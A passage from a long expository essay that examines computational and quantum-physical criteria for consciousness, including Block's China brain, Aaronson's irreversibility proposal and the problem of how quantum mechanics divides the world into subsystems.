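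The requirement about unused transitions raises another difficulty. Suppose someone jams a circuit in a simulated brain during an hour when the circuit would have stayed idle anyway. The jam changes nothing else that happens in that hour, but it changes the system's organisation, because the system would have behaved differently if it had needed the circuit. The philosopher Tim Maudlin finds it implausible that jamming an idle part could remove an experience. But if unused transitions don't matter, the objection about the rock applies again. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a finite period every open system reproduces the sequence of states that a program goes through on a given run. A computational functionalist therefore has to accept that experience depends partly on things that never happen. IIT has the same consequence because it counts inactive units,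 so this difficulty is not a reason to prefer IIT.

### Block's nation

Aaronson, who suspects that consciousness also requires irreversible change, lists several cases that any computational view must address. The best known is in *The China Brain* (Block 1978), which describes a nation of a billion people with two-way radios who control an artificial body for an hour. Satellites display a symbol for the system's current state. Each person watches for one combination of state and input, and responds with a fixed output and a new symbol. Together they follow a table that describes some human being, yet it seems absurd that the nation as a whole would feel pain.

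Block anticipates the reply that brains seem just as unlikely to have experiences. He replies that we know brains can have experiences because we have experiences ourselves, but we have no such knowledge about the nation. Its cries are also poor evidence of pain, since its designers built it to imitate us. He would accept the absurd conclusion only if there were an independent reason to believe the theory that implies it.

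Chalmers tries to supply that reason with his replacement argument. Instead of replacing the neurons with chips, one can replace them with tiny people who do the same jobs, then move the people outside the head and connect them by radio. Anyone who accepts the argument for silicon has no obvious step at which to reject it here. The experience would belong to the whole system, and the individual people would not share it, just as individual neurons do not.

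A defender can also question the size of Block's nation. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses Paul and Patricia Churchland's claim that a table adequate to a human mind would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 people. Nobody has intuitions about a crowd of that size. But this reply doesn't help if each person plays the part of about a hundred neurons instead of following one line of a table, because Block's billion people would then be enough for the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons. On Chalmers's later account, this neuron version matters more than Block's original. The original nation has a single overall state, shown by the satellites, so it lacks the separate components that Chalmers requires. The nation of neurons has them, so a defender must accept that it is conscious.

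### The lookup table

A table could list a person's response to every possible sequence of sensations. If only two sensations were possible each second, a table covering one hour would need more than 10¹⁰⁸³ rows. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a version made of spreadsheets, in which each row contains an incoming signal, the outgoing signal, and the number of the sheet to open next. If a radio link connected the spreadsheets to a human body, they would make the body behave exactly as the person would.

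Most computational functionalists can deny that the table is conscious, because it replaces billions of interacting neurons with a single search. Chalmers's requirement of separate components also implies that it isn't conscious. Aaronson also asks why anyone would have to consult the table for it to produce the person's consciousness. A functionalist can reply that a computation is a process, and a table that nobody consults goes through no steps.

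Pelczar accepts that a system with the right inputs and outputs has a mind whatever happens in between, and supports this with his own version of dancing qualia. Chalmers faces a difficulty if we replace one neuron with a small lookup table, then two neurons with one table, and so on until one table replaces the whole brain. The person's behaviour never changes, but Chalmers can reply that the organisation changes, and that beliefs may disappear along with the components that supported them. He then has to say at what point a person who still talks sensibly about the colour red stops having beliefs about it.

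### One program run three times

Aaronson describes a computer that runs a brain simulation three times and takes a majority vote. Chalmers's test suggests that the computer contains three minds if the vote comes only at the end, because each run goes through the right transitions whatever the others do. This holds even if the runs take place on different planets or in different centuries. If the computer instead compares the copies after every step and corrects any that disagree, the test suggests there is only one mind. No copy then has the right transitions by itself, because the other two can overwrite its state, so each set of three matching memory cells acts as one component.

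This holds only on a strict reading. Chalmers says that the transitions must occur in all situations, "or perhaps most", and since errors are rare, a reading that accepts "most" would also count the corrected copies separately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a related case, in which insulation is gradually inserted along every wire of a computer until it becomes two computers running the same program. Before the insulation goes in, the two halves of each wire affect each other, so neither half of the computer meets the test by itself, but afterwards both do. Bostrom thinks such cases can produce a fractional number of experiences. A defender who wants whole numbers has to say how much insulation is enough to produce two.

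### The encrypted brain

*Fully homomorphic encryption*, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry discovered, lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Aaronson's former student Andy Drucker suggested encrypting a brain simulation this way and hiding the only key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer would seem to turn random strings into other random strings.

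The encrypted simulation can pass the test that the rock fails, although in both cases we need an elaborate matching to find the brain. Suppose the computer encrypts each bit separately and stores it in its own place. The key then matches each stored string to a bit, and the matching gives the right next step for every combination of bits, including combinations that never occur. The matching exists whether or not anyone knows it, so a defender can say that the simulation is conscious and that the key matters only to someone who wants to talk to the simulated person.

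An enormous number of strings stand for the same bit, and without the key they appear to have nothing in common. Chalmers can't object to grouping them together, since he knows of no objective distinction between natural and unnatural groupings that would rule this out. His rule about separate regions causes more trouble, because some encryption schemes pack many bits into a single string, so the simulated neurons would no longer occupy separate regions. On a strict reading of the rule, the unpacked simulation would be conscious but the packed one would not, although they differ only in how an engineer chose to store the data.

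## The view that consciousness requires irreversible change

Encrypted and triplicated brain simulations are possible because a program can be copied, rerun and rewound, which nobody knows how to do with a brain. In 2014 Aaronson proposed a condition on consciousness that would make this difference matter. He doesn't claim the condition is correct, and he admits he has no argument for it from first principles that he finds convincing. He thinks it deserves attention because it would remove so many puzzles if true.

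### Turning small events into lasting records

On this view, a conscious system must take a full part in the arrow of time. It must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records that last and that others could copy. Suppose the motion of a few atoms determines whether a neuron fires, and the neuron determines whether a woman orders tea or coffee. Her order leaves traces in the waiter's memory, the air and the light leaving the café, and nobody could gather them all up again.

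Aaronson offers this only as a necessary condition. Single qubits decohere too, and he doesn't think that makes them conscious. A conscious system would also need the right organisation, which he doesn't claim to know how to specify. He also doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, because he sees no evidence that it processes information non-classically. His condition requires quantum effects only at the smallest scale, before the amplification.

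One reader objected that every large object meets the condition, because nobody could remove every physical trace of moving a stapler. A laptop also gives off heat, which is irreversible. Aaronson answered that the irreversible events must be inseparable from what the system does. He introduced the idea of a *clean digital abstraction layer* to explain when they are separable.

A system has such a layer if an outside observer could obtain a large-scale description of the system without destroying the system. The description must predict the system's behaviour very accurately, given its surroundings, and represent any quantum uncertainty as random noise with known statistics.

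A Geiger counter has a clear boundary between its large-scale workings and microscopic events, even though it amplifies the decay of a single atom into a click. Two counters beside identical sources click at different times, but physicists can calculate the statistics of the clicks, which are the same for both. The randomness can therefore count as part of what the counter detects rather than part of the counter. A laptop has such a boundary too. If someone copied the voltages in its transistors to a second laptop, the second would respond to everything in the same way, however much heat the first had given off.

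It is an open question how much detail about a brain would be needed to predict a person. Perhaps a map of the neurons and the strengths of their connections would be enough. But processes inside the cells constantly disturb the neurons, so a good prediction might need details, such as the states of individual ion channels, that nobody could read without wrecking the brain. If the details went down to the quantum level, copying them might be impossible, because the *no-cloning theorem* says that no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state exactly. Outsiders might then be unable to give even reliable probabilities for what the person would do next. Aaronson says he would give up his proposal and accept the computational view if scientists ever did copy brains and predict behavior with reliable probabilities.

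One reader objected to the idea that consciousness depends on something like shoddy design. Engineers try to protect machines from stray particles, and a better-protected machine would be a worse candidate for consciousness. Brains also seem fairly robust, and most of what people do on a bus is easy to predict. If only a few of a person's choices depended on amplified fluctuations, it would be hard to see why those few should make the rest of her day feel like anything.

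### A simulation that is run and then undone

Suppose a quantum computer simulates a brain by applying a reversible operation U, and then applies its inverse, U⁻¹. Quantum programmers often do this to clear away leftover data, which would otherwise destroy interference as the stray second qubit did in the earlier example. Does the simulated person have the same thoughts twice, the second time in reverse, or does she have none, since U⁻¹ returns everything to how it was before U?

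On Aaronson's proposal, a simulated person is not conscious at any stage of a simulation that is later reversed. To reverse the simulation, engineers would have to use quantum error correction to keep it from decohering, so it would leave no lasting records.

He also has a moral reason for caring about reversibility. He worries that denying consciousness to a machine that behaves like a person is no better than denying it to people of another race, so he wants a difference between machines and people that outsiders can check and that plausibly matters morally. Reversibility might be such a difference, because an owner can restore a deleted program from a backup, and an operator can run a tortured reversible simulation backwards to remove both the injury and the memory of it.

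Aaronson applies this to Schrödinger's cat, which is supposed to be in a superposition of alive and dead. To demonstrate the superposition, experimenters would have to make the two branches interfere. They might use an operation U that takes the living cat to some common state and an operation V that takes the dead cat to the same state. Applying V and then U⁻¹ would turn the dead cat into the living one. Anyone able to do the experiment could therefore revive the cat, and Aaronson doubts that we should call such a cat dead.

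One reader thought it cowardly to count torture as real only if evidence of it survives. Aaronson replied that he excludes only cases in which the laws of physics leave no trace at all. If a supernova destroyed the Earth, light travelling away from the planet would still carry traces of what people had suffered, even if nobody ever read them. This answers the charge of cowardice, but someone may still have felt a harm that can be undone.

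### Asking a question with small amplitude

A second quantum puzzle builds on a thought experiment named after the physicist Lev Vaidman. A package may contain a bomb that explodes if anyone looks inside. The experimenter sets up a superposition of looking and not looking. In each round, the experimenter moves a small amplitude ε onto "look".

If there is no bomb, these amplitudes add up, and after about 1/ε rounds a measurement has a good chance of finding "look". If there is a bomb, it acts as a measurement in every round. It explodes with probability ε², and otherwise the amplitude on "look" goes back to zero. Over all the rounds, the chance of an explosion is about

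(1/ε) × ε² = ε.

With ε = 0.01 there are 100 rounds. If there is no bomb, the final measurement gives "look" about 71 per cent of the time. If there is a bomb, the experimenter has about a 1 per cent chance of being blown up and otherwise gets "don't look". Repeating the procedure a few times makes it nearly certain whether there is a bomb, and a smaller ε makes the risk as small as one likes.

In the *Vaidman brain*, a quantum simulation of someone's brain replaces the package, and her answering "yes" to some question corresponds to the bomb. The experimenter can learn that she would say "yes" even though the simulation has run with a total probability of only ε. It is unclear whether she was conscious only in that small fraction of the quantum state or whether the whole arrangement was conscious.

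One of Aaronson's readers suggested using this to find out, without making anyone suffer, whether a plan would cause suffering. Aaronson asked how small ε would have to be, and what would follow if amplitude were irrelevant. If every branch that contains the simulation counts in full, 100 rounds would be far worse than running the simulation once.

His proposal implies that nobody suffers in any branch, because this procedure also requires the simulation to stay coherent. That resolves the puzzle, but so would any other condition under which coherent quantum simulations are not conscious.

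On this view, a lookup table is not conscious unless someone builds it without a clean abstraction layer. It may be impossible to encrypt a simulation of a conscious brain, because the fluctuations the brain amplifies would not be encrypted. Three runs of one program produce three minds only if each run is tied to its own decoherence events.

### Brains that form by chance

A *Boltzmann brain* is a chance fluctuation in the nearly empty universe of the far future that forms a brain, complete with false memories of a life like yours. Such a fluctuation is extremely improbable at any given time and place, but if the universe lasts forever, there will be infinitely many of them. Some cosmologists worry that a typical observer with your experiences would then be a Boltzmann brain. Most Boltzmann brains would freeze after a single thought. On Aaronson's proposal, you can't be one, because they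 leave no lasting records and so aren't conscious.

A reader asked about larger fluctuations that last long enough to amplify small events and keep the records for a while. One of Aaronson's two replies draws on an argument by Kim Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack that the late universe will settle into a state that never changes. Measuring that state might reveal a brain, but nobody will be there to measure it, so nothing decoheres and no brain ever forms.

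His other reply narrows the condition by requiring that the fluctuations go back to the very early universe and that nobody has measured or recorded them since. In his 2016 talk *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson explains that someone who knew the complete quantum state of everything that could have influenced you up to some moment could predict and copy you. So if you are unpredictable, other people's ignorance must extend back to the universe's initial state. A Boltzmann brain has no such connection to that state.

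This view makes consciousness depend on a system's history. Two brains could be identical atom for atom, in identical surroundings, yet only the one that grew in the ordinary way would be conscious. A physical criterion for consciousness would therefore have to include a system's past as well as its present state.

### Photons and mirrors

Under Aaronson's post, a commenter called wolfgang described a large quantum computer that thinks deep thoughts without decohering, and so isn't conscious on this view. The commenter then asked whether the computer would suddenly become conscious if a single photon escaped from it into space.

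Aaronson replied that one photon carries away only a few qubits of information, too few to matter on any plausible version of his view. But if the amount matters, some number of photons must be enough, and he doesn't suggest one. The amount of information also isn't a simple guide, because one photon that records whether the computer thought "yes" or "no" destroys all the interference between those two branches while leaving it intact within each. Another reader suggested treating the condition as a matter of degree instead of a sharp line, which Aaronson called a very fair reaction.

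Wolfgang then put a mirror in the photons' path. In one position it sends them back into the computer, which restores reversibility, and in the other it lets them escape for good. A radioactive device sets the mirror to either position with equal probability, so the computer might be conscious half the time, always, or in a superposition of conscious and not conscious.

If someone *could* have restored reversibility, Aaronson instead takes that as a sign that the computer isn't conscious, even if the photons do escape. The same reasoning might apply to people. If aliens could enclose the Earth in a perfectly reversible box without interfering with anyone's brain, humans would fail the condition even if the aliens never came. Since humans are conscious, the proposal would then be false. Aaronson doubts the aliens could do this, because ordinary mirrors would presumably leak or fall apart long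 before the branches inside came back together.

### The far future

People at the workshop raised a similar objection that doesn't involve aliens. Suppose the solar system lay inside an anti-de Sitter boundary, which would reflect everything that reached it. The matter inside would evolve reversibly forever, and its branches would separate and recombine infinitely many times. On this view, nobody there would be conscious.

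Aaronson's answer relies on cosmology. Our universe seems to be expanding at an accelerating rate, so light carrying records of what we do is heading for a horizon from which it can never return. If cosmologists found that the light would come back, he would conclude that his proposal had failed, not that nobody had ever been conscious.

He accepts that one might have to wait billions of years to be certain that something met his condition, because its decoherence would have to be permanent. He thinks this is less bad than it sounds, because consciousness presumably plays no role in the basic laws of physics, so the future would not be acting on the past. It is still strange that whether a headache hurts today could depend on where some light ends up. This dependence also fits poorly with his answer about the mirror, where the mere possibility of reversal was enough to decide the question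 immediately.

Some of the audience proposed that whether a system counts as conscious should depend on the observer. If beings outside our universe were running it as a simulation that they could copy and rewind, they should regard us as unconscious, while we should still regard one another as conscious. Aaronson was happy with this version. But whether a system has experience doesn't seem to depend on who is observing it. One reader said he would reject any account that allowed that he might not be conscious.

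### Irreversible here and now

Luke Somers, another commenter, proposed that only local irreversibility matters. He imagines a quantum computer that simulates a person, Alice, along with a much larger store of clean bits, all set to 0, called Alice's Room. Alice's thinking uses operations that lose information. An AND gate that outputs 0, for example, could have had any of three inputs. Reversible hardware has to put the lost information somewhere, so Alice takes a clean 0 from the Room and returns a bit that may be 0 or 1.

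After a while, a quantum coin toss decides whether the Room sheds its used bits into outer space or the computer runs everything backwards to the start. The two cases are identical up to the toss, so Somers thinks it makes no sense for Alice to have been conscious in only one of them. He thinks she is conscious as long as she has clean bits to use. If nobody cleans the Room, she will eventually draw a 1 where she needs a 0, and her thinking will break down. People inside an anti-de Sitter boundary would likewise be conscious until their own waste heat killed them, long before anything reversed.

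This version improves on the original by needing no information about the distant future, but it gives up much of the original's appeal. An ordinary computer also dumps waste heat, and Somers accepts that even a brain simulation carried out by people passing slips of paper would be conscious. The undone simulation becomes a puzzle again, because Alice is conscious during the forward run. Somers can say that the backward run happens to her state and isn't a process of thinking, but that needs further argument. His condition also relies on the line between Alice and her Room, because the two together are perfectly reversible.

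### Coherence as a reason for doubt

Aaronson's proposal is nearly the opposite of Porter's view that a mind is one large entangled system. If engineers could keep such a system coherent and undo its changes at will, Aaronson would take that as a reason to think it wasn't conscious. Georgiev's theory conflicts less directly with Aaronson's, because each of its entangled selves ends in a collapse that sends signals to the muscles, and those signals could leave lasting records.

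David Pearce, who also commented on the post, explicitly takes the opposite view, that decoherence destroys minds instead of making them possible. He believes that superpositions of neurons hold the parts of an experience together. He accepts Tegmark's calculation that such superpositions in the brain last less than a trillionth of a second, so on his view minds would have to exist within that time. Aaronson's condition concerns what happens after the coherence has gone, when the records remain.

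## Whether physics divides the world into subsystems in only one way

A criterion for consciousness has to specify where a system ends and its surroundings begin, whether a mind is an entangled whole, as Porter thinks, or something that leaves records in its surroundings, as Aaronson suggests. The basic formalism of quantum mechanics does not specify this boundary. The same state can be entangled under one factorisation into subsystems and a product state under another. Unless something in physics singles out one factorisation, there is no fact about whether a given system is a single tensor factor.

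### Two qubits, divided in two ways

Two qubits have four maximally entangled states known as the *Bell states*:

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2, (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2.

Every state of the pair is a superposition of these four, just as it is a superposition of |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩. We can therefore describe the pair with two new bits. The *parity* bit is 0 if the qubits agree and 1 if they differ. The *phase* bit is 0 if the sign in the middle is a plus and 1 if it is a minus. If we write the parity bit and then the phase bit in square brackets, the Bell states are [00], [01], [10] and [11].

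The entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 is now [00], a product in which parity and phase each have a state of their own. Next take (|0⟩ + |1⟩)|0⟩/√2, which is a product of the original qubits. Since |00⟩ = ([00] + [01])/√2 and |10⟩ = ([10] − [11])/√2, it equals

([00] + [01] + [10] − [11])/2.

A state a[00] + b[01] + c[10] + d[11] is a product only if ad = bc. Here ad is −¼ and bc is ¼, so parity and phase are entangled, in fact maximally, with one bit of entanglement entropy. If we use the original qubits, Georgiev's rule for counting minds gives one mind for the first state and two for the second, but if we use parity and phase, it gives two for the first and one for the second. For some states, such as |00⟩, the count doesn't change, because they are products either way.

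Whether a process creates entanglement also depends on the division. Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd, in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, give the example of exchanging the two qubits. The exchange turns |0⟩(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)|0⟩/√2, which creates no entanglement between the qubits. If the system is divided into parity and phase instead, the same exchange turns the product ([00] + [01] + [10] + [11])/2 into the maximally entangled state above.

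Facts about location, which the list of amplitudes doesn't contain, may show that the original qubits are the real parts. The qubits might be two electrons in two different places, while parity and phase aren't anywhere in particular.

### Changing variables for two particles

Arkhipov makes use of this freedom when he argues that two strongly interacting particles have no consciousness, because their centre of mass R and their separation r do not affect each other. This is true of the forces, but the state may not factor in the same variables. Suppose two particles of equal mass move along a line, each with its own bell-shaped wave packet, so that their joint state is proportional to

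exp(−r₁²/a) × exp(−r₂²/b).

Substituting r₁ = R + r/2 and r₂ = R − r/2 produces the term −Rr(1/a − 1/b) in the exponent. Unless the packets are equally wide, this term makes the centre of mass entangled with the separation, even though the particles are not entangled with each other. The change of variables that removed the interaction has created the non-separability that Arkhipov identifies with consciousness.

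Arkhipov needs a rule that allows the centre of mass and excludes most other choices of variables. Any pure state is a product under some factorisation, just as the Bell state became [00]. So if he allowed every change of variables and required that the state fail to factor in all of them, a brain in a pure state would have no consciousness either.

### Tegmark's quantum factorisation problem

The light in a room can be described as regions of space that pass energy to their neighbours, or as waves that each fill the whole room and oscillate independently. These are two factorisations of the same field, and people experience the world in terms of the first. Tegmark asks why, and calls this the *quantum factorisation problem*. He imagines having only the Hamiltonian and the state of the world, as two unlabelled tables of numbers, and asks whether his conditions for consciousness would pick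 out the familiar division into objects in space.

His independence principle suggests looking for the parts that interact least. Suppose a system has four energy levels, 0, 1, 5 and 6. We can treat it as two qubits that don't interact, one with energies 0 and 1 and the other with 0 and 5, because the four possible sums are exactly the four levels. If the highest level were 7 instead of 6, even the best division would leave a small interaction, which would shift each level up or down by ¼.

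Tegmark proved that sorting states of definite energy in this way always gives a division with the least possible interaction. But nothing observable changes in a state of definite energy. He shows that decoherence would drive each part of such a division towards an unchanging state, so all change would stop in a universe divided into maximally independent objects. He calls this the Quantum Zeno Paradox. Clocks and brains change, so they can't be parts of such a division.

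The integration principle fails for a different reason. Tegmark measures integration by the mutual information between two parts of a system, using the division that leaves the least. If we can only sort given bits into two groups, a great deal can remain in principle. He estimates at most about 37 bits for a standard model of memory with as many neurons as a brain, and about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits for an ideal code of the same size. Quantum mechanics also allows us to redefine the bits, which makes integration much lower. It drops to zero for both the entangled pair and the two coins glued together. We can describe the coins by whether they agree, which is certain, and whether the first is heads, which is random, and neither bit carries information about the other.

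His numerical search suggested that no quantum state of any size can retain more than about 0.25 bits of integrated information. The highest value he found was for two qubits, with three of the four basis states equally likely and the fourth impossible. For 20 qubits divided into two groups of ten, the maximum falls to 0.042 bits. People are plainly aware of more than a quarter of a bit, so he concludes that this definition of integration is missing something.

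Following a system over time does not help much. Tegmark took a random state of two qubits and a random Hamiltonian, and used a computer to search for the factorisation that kept the parts least entangled at nine successive moments. The average entropy fell to 0.0009 bits. He gives the starting value as 1.1 bits, although the entropy of a single qubit cannot exceed 1. The search had eight adjustable parameters, and the number of parameters grows exponentially with the number of qubits, so he expects larger systems to look nearly separable for long periods. He warns that the calculation leaves out the effect of observation and may not bear on what people perceive.

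He had more success with a principle he calls autonomy, which favours dividing the world into parts that change a lot but depend little on what is outside them. In a working classical computer, the bits determine their own future almost perfectly. If we moved the computer's boundary to include even a little of the surrounding air, its state would be disturbed about 10¹⁵ times a second, while it performs only around 10⁹ steps of computation in that time. The boundary around the bits is therefore much better than any boundary close to it. This shows that some boundaries can be physically better than others without anyone choosing them, though it doesn't rule out an equally good division that looks nothing like a computer.

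The favoured boundary still depends on the state. A clock is autonomous if we separate off the region that contains it, and that region changes when the clock moves. If the clock is in a superposition of two places, each branch needs its own factorisation. Tegmark concludes that we should not expect a single correct factorisation of the world. He would rather use a criterion to identify the conscious observers first, and then a rule to determine the factorisation each of them perceives. Porter and Georgiev can't take this approach, because their theories need the factorisation to identify the observers.

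### Letting the observables decide

Zanardi and colleagues propose that the parts of a system are whatever people can control and measure separately. They set three conditions. Each part must correspond to a set of operations that someone can carry out, operations on one part must not affect the others, and the operations combined must be enough to do anything that can be done to the whole. Sets of operations that satisfy these conditions determine a factorisation.

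The original qubits satisfy the two mathematical conditions, and so do parity and phase. *The entanglement or separability of mixed quantum states* (2012) proves a similar theorem for two parts that requires only independence and completeness, and both divisions meet those requirements. The choice between them therefore depends on which properties an experimenter can access. In some designs for quantum computers, it is easier to control the interaction between two electrons than to control either electron's spin, and Zanardi and colleagues argue that parity and phase then have the same status as the original qubits.

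The division into subsystems can also change when an experimenter's access changes. If she can control three spins one at a time, they are three qubits. If she can only adjust the interactions between them and apply the same magnetic field to all three, a part of their state space divides into two qubits instead. This is harmless in the proposal itself, which is a theory of what engineers can do with entanglement, but in a theory of consciousness it would mean that new laboratory equipment could change how many minds there are.

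A defender could appeal to how the surroundings interact with a system instead of what an experimenter can access. Air molecules and light strike a brain at particular places, which gives places a special role whether or not anyone is experimenting. But Tegmark points out that we can't talk about how a system interacts with the rest of the world until we have separated the two, so the original problem remains.

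### Letting the energies decide

Without a factorisation, a Hamiltonian amounts to a list of energies, because everything else about it depends on how we choose to write it down. Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) argue in *Locality from the Spectrum* that this list is usually enough to recover the system's parts if they interact *locally*, meaning that each term in the Hamiltonian involves only a few parts. For example, magnets in a row might affect only their neighbours.

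A random list of energies has essentially no chance of fitting any such description. Ten qubits, for example, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 energies, but a Hamiltonian in which they interact only in pairs has 436 adjustable numbers. If a list does fit, Cotler and colleagues think that almost always only one local division produces it.

They proved part of this. For a given number of qubits and a given kind of locality, if one Hamiltonian has a unique local division, then almost all do. To find such an example, they generated 1,000 random Hamiltonians for short chains of qubits and searched by computer for other local Hamiltonians with the same energies. Every search found only the original or a trivial variant of it. This is good evidence for short, uniform chains, but extending the result to systems of other sizes is a conjecture, and the proofs cover only finite systems.

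One exception is the Ising chain, a standard model of *n* magnets in a row, in which neighbouring magnets tend to align while a sideways field acts on each. We can describe the chain using variables for whether each pair of neighbours agrees, plus one for the direction of the last magnet, instead of using the direction of every magnet. Except at the ends of the chain, the Hamiltonian has the same form in these variables, with the strengths of the alignment and the field exchanged.

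If the chain is in a superposition of "all up" and "all down", the magnets form one entangled whole with *n* parts. In the new variables, the same state is a product of *n* separate states, because each pair of neighbours definitely agrees and only the direction of the last magnet is in a superposition. Georgiev's rule therefore gives one mind under the first description and *n* under the second, and locality gives no reason to prefer either.

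*Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) continues this line of work. It reports that a preferred division into qubits can emerge from the energies alone, and that such divisions survive small changes in how strongly the qubits interact. It also describes a proposal by Freedman and Zini in which the preferred parts appear through spontaneous symmetry breaking, much as a round magnet settles on one direction although the laws governing it favour none.

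The physicist Cristi Stoica objects, in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024), that any method that uses only the energies leads to infinitely many factorisations. Time evolution shows why. Suppose two qubits are in a product state at noon and have become entangled by one o'clock. We can define two new qubits by carrying the old division forward with the system's own evolution for an hour. This evolution leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged, so the Hamiltonian has the same form for the new qubits as for the old ones. But the state at one o'clock is related to the new qubits as the noon state was to the old ones, so it is a product state of the new qubits. The same construction works for any other length of time.

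Cotler and colleagues count all these divisions as equivalent, since the Hamiltonian has the same form in each. That is reasonable for identifying the kinds of parts and how they interact, but not enough for counting minds, because whether the qubits are entangled now depends on which of the equivalent divisions one uses. Tegmark found a similar problem with choosing the best factorisation afresh at each moment. The changing factorisation could cancel the evolution of the state, so that time would seem to stand still.

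A successful rule therefore needs more than a list of energies. Carral, Garay and Vidotto conclude in *On the tensorial structure of general covariant quantum systems* (2023) that a quantum theory has to specify its observables and how they relate to the dynamics. Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh have proposed looking for the division in which one part behaves most like a classical object, staying fairly localised and becoming entangled with the rest only slowly. This seems a promising way to identify objects such as tables and planets. But it ranks divisions by how classically one part behaves, so it would give the exact boundary Porter wants only if one division scored higher than every other.

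### How everything becomes one factor

If physics does supply a fixed factorisation, perhaps into small regions of space, then almost no state is a product. This is the opposite of the difficulty we face when we can choose the factorisation freely, because we can then make any pure state a product.

A pure state of ten qubits takes 2,046 real numbers to specify, not counting its overall size and phase, which have no physical meaning. A product of ten single-qubit states takes only 20. Even a state in which one qubit factors out from the other nine takes only 1,024. States that factor at all therefore have zero volume in the space of possible states, just as a line has zero area on a page.

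The actual world might be in one of the rare states that factor, but interactions would not leave it there for long. Let two qubits each start in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and let them interact in a way that affects only |11⟩, whose phase θ grows steadily. Their state becomes

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + e^(iθ)|11⟩)/2.

By the test used above, this state is a product only if e^(iθ) = 1, which holds at the start and then only at the instants when θ completes a full turn. At all other times the qubits are entangled, however weak the interaction is. With many qubits, the instants when all of them are unentangled again become extremely rare.

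Ordinary objects interact constantly with their surroundings. Tegmark mentions that around 10²⁵ air molecules strike a bowling ball every second. They strike a person's head in much the same way, and the head also exchanges light with the walls of the room. If quantum states never collapse, a strict rule that treats each unfactorable whole as one system will soon group the brain with the air, the walls and other people's brains, leaving the universe with at most one mind.

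### Stopping the spread

Porter's jumps between sets of tensor factors would keep minds separate if they happened often enough and in the right places. But he still needs a rule for the jumps, and it must determine more than their timing. His example takes three qubits as given and covers only how they are grouped. A complete rule would also have to explain why the world jumps to factors built from those qubits rather than to factors built from parities and phases.

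Georgiev's proposed energy threshold specifies when collapse occurs, but it constrains only how much energy a cluster contains, not which particles are in it. The rule would allow a cluster that reaches the threshold to include half a brain and some of the surrounding blood and bone. The state after collapse is also a product state only relative to some choice of parts.

Someone who rejects collapse could ignore entanglement below a minimum amount. Consider

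√0.999|00⟩ + √0.001|11⟩.

Its entanglement entropy is

−0.999 log₂ 0.999 − 0.001 log₂ 0.001 ≈ 0.011 bits,

so little that for nearly all purposes we can treat the qubits as separate. With a minimum of 0.01 bits, however, they form one system, and with a minimum of 0.02 bits they form two. Nothing in the physics marks either number as special, so the boundary would again depend on someone's choice.

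Small amounts of entanglement also add up. If 100 such pairs connect two groups of qubits, with one member of each pair in each group, the groups share about 1.14 bits of entanglement, more than a Bell state has. A minimum applied to the total could therefore join the groups, even though a minimum applied to each pair would separate them. Similarly, replacing each pair with |00⟩ is an excellent approximation for one pair but a poor one for a thousand, because the probability of finding the real state in the simplified one falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

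Tegmark suggests another way to keep an observer separate without a physical collapse. An observer always finds herself in one definite state of mind, and if we condition on that state, the state of the world is a product of her state and the state of everything else. This explains why people don't feel entangled with their surroundings. But we have to know which degrees of freedom make up the observer before we can condition on her state, so this method can't determine where her mind ends.

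### Electrons have no identity of their own

So far the parts have been distinguishable, like a first and a second qubit. Electrons are not. The laws of physics require the joint state of two electrons to change sign if we exchange their labels. For one electron on the left with spin up and one on the right with spin down, this gives

(|left, up⟩|right, down⟩ − |right, down⟩|left, up⟩)/√2.

This formula doesn't factor, although it just describes one electron here and another there. Taken literally, the same requirement would make all the electrons in the universe a single entangled whole.

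Physicists can treat places, rather than particles, as the parts of a system. A single electron in a superposition of left and right is then an entangled state of two places, (|1,0⟩ + |0,1⟩)/√2, where the digits give the number of electrons on the left and on the right. The same state is therefore one simple thing or an entangled pair, depending on whether we take particles or places as the parts.

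Dividing a system by place doesn't give an ordinary factorisation for electrons either. Cotler and colleagues explain that swapping the order of two basic mathematical operations on electrons at different places can change the sign of the result, which never happens with operations on separate tensor factors. For electrons along a line, a change of variables turns the system into ordinary qubits and keeps local interactions local, but in two or three dimensions the straightforward version of that change makes them non-local. Theories like electromagnetism have a related problem, because their physical states obey constraints that link neighbouring regions.

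Physicists handle both cases by assigning each region the set of measurements that can be made there, without requiring the regions to be tensor factors. A theory of consciousness could do this too, but it would need a new definition of an entangled whole. Porter suggests that the self might be a set of entangled electrons in microtubules, but without that definition no one could say how many such selves a given brain contains.

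## Where small subsystems end and big ones begin

Even if physics supplied one correct way to divide the world into tensor factors, Porter would still have to say which factors are big enough to be minds. The commenter who devised the quantum box asked why the line between small and big factors would be any less fuzzy than the macrostates Porter rejects. A factor of two particles is small and one of 10²⁰ is presumably big, but it is hard to see why the line should fall at any particular number between them.

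### Porter's lower bound

Porter replied that the basic difference is between conscious and unconscious factors. In a finished theory, a conscious factor would contain some definite mathematical structure that other factors lack, but he couldn't say which structure because he didn't have the theory. He took the size of a factor to be its number of internal degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which its state can vary. A structure rich enough for consciousness presumably can't fit into a very small factor, so there should be a smallest size that can hold it. Factors below that size are defined as small and cannot be conscious, while the rest are big but may still lack the structure.

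Earlier in the discussion, Porter said one would expect *any* big factor, in an organism or elsewhere, to correspond to some sort of consciousness. His later answer is more cautious, since it allows for big factors with no experience. When asked how to tell whether a system is conscious, he said one would apply the finished theory to the data, as in any field with a well-tested theory. Until then, he said, researchers should concentrate on cases that help them build the theory, such as general anaesthesia.

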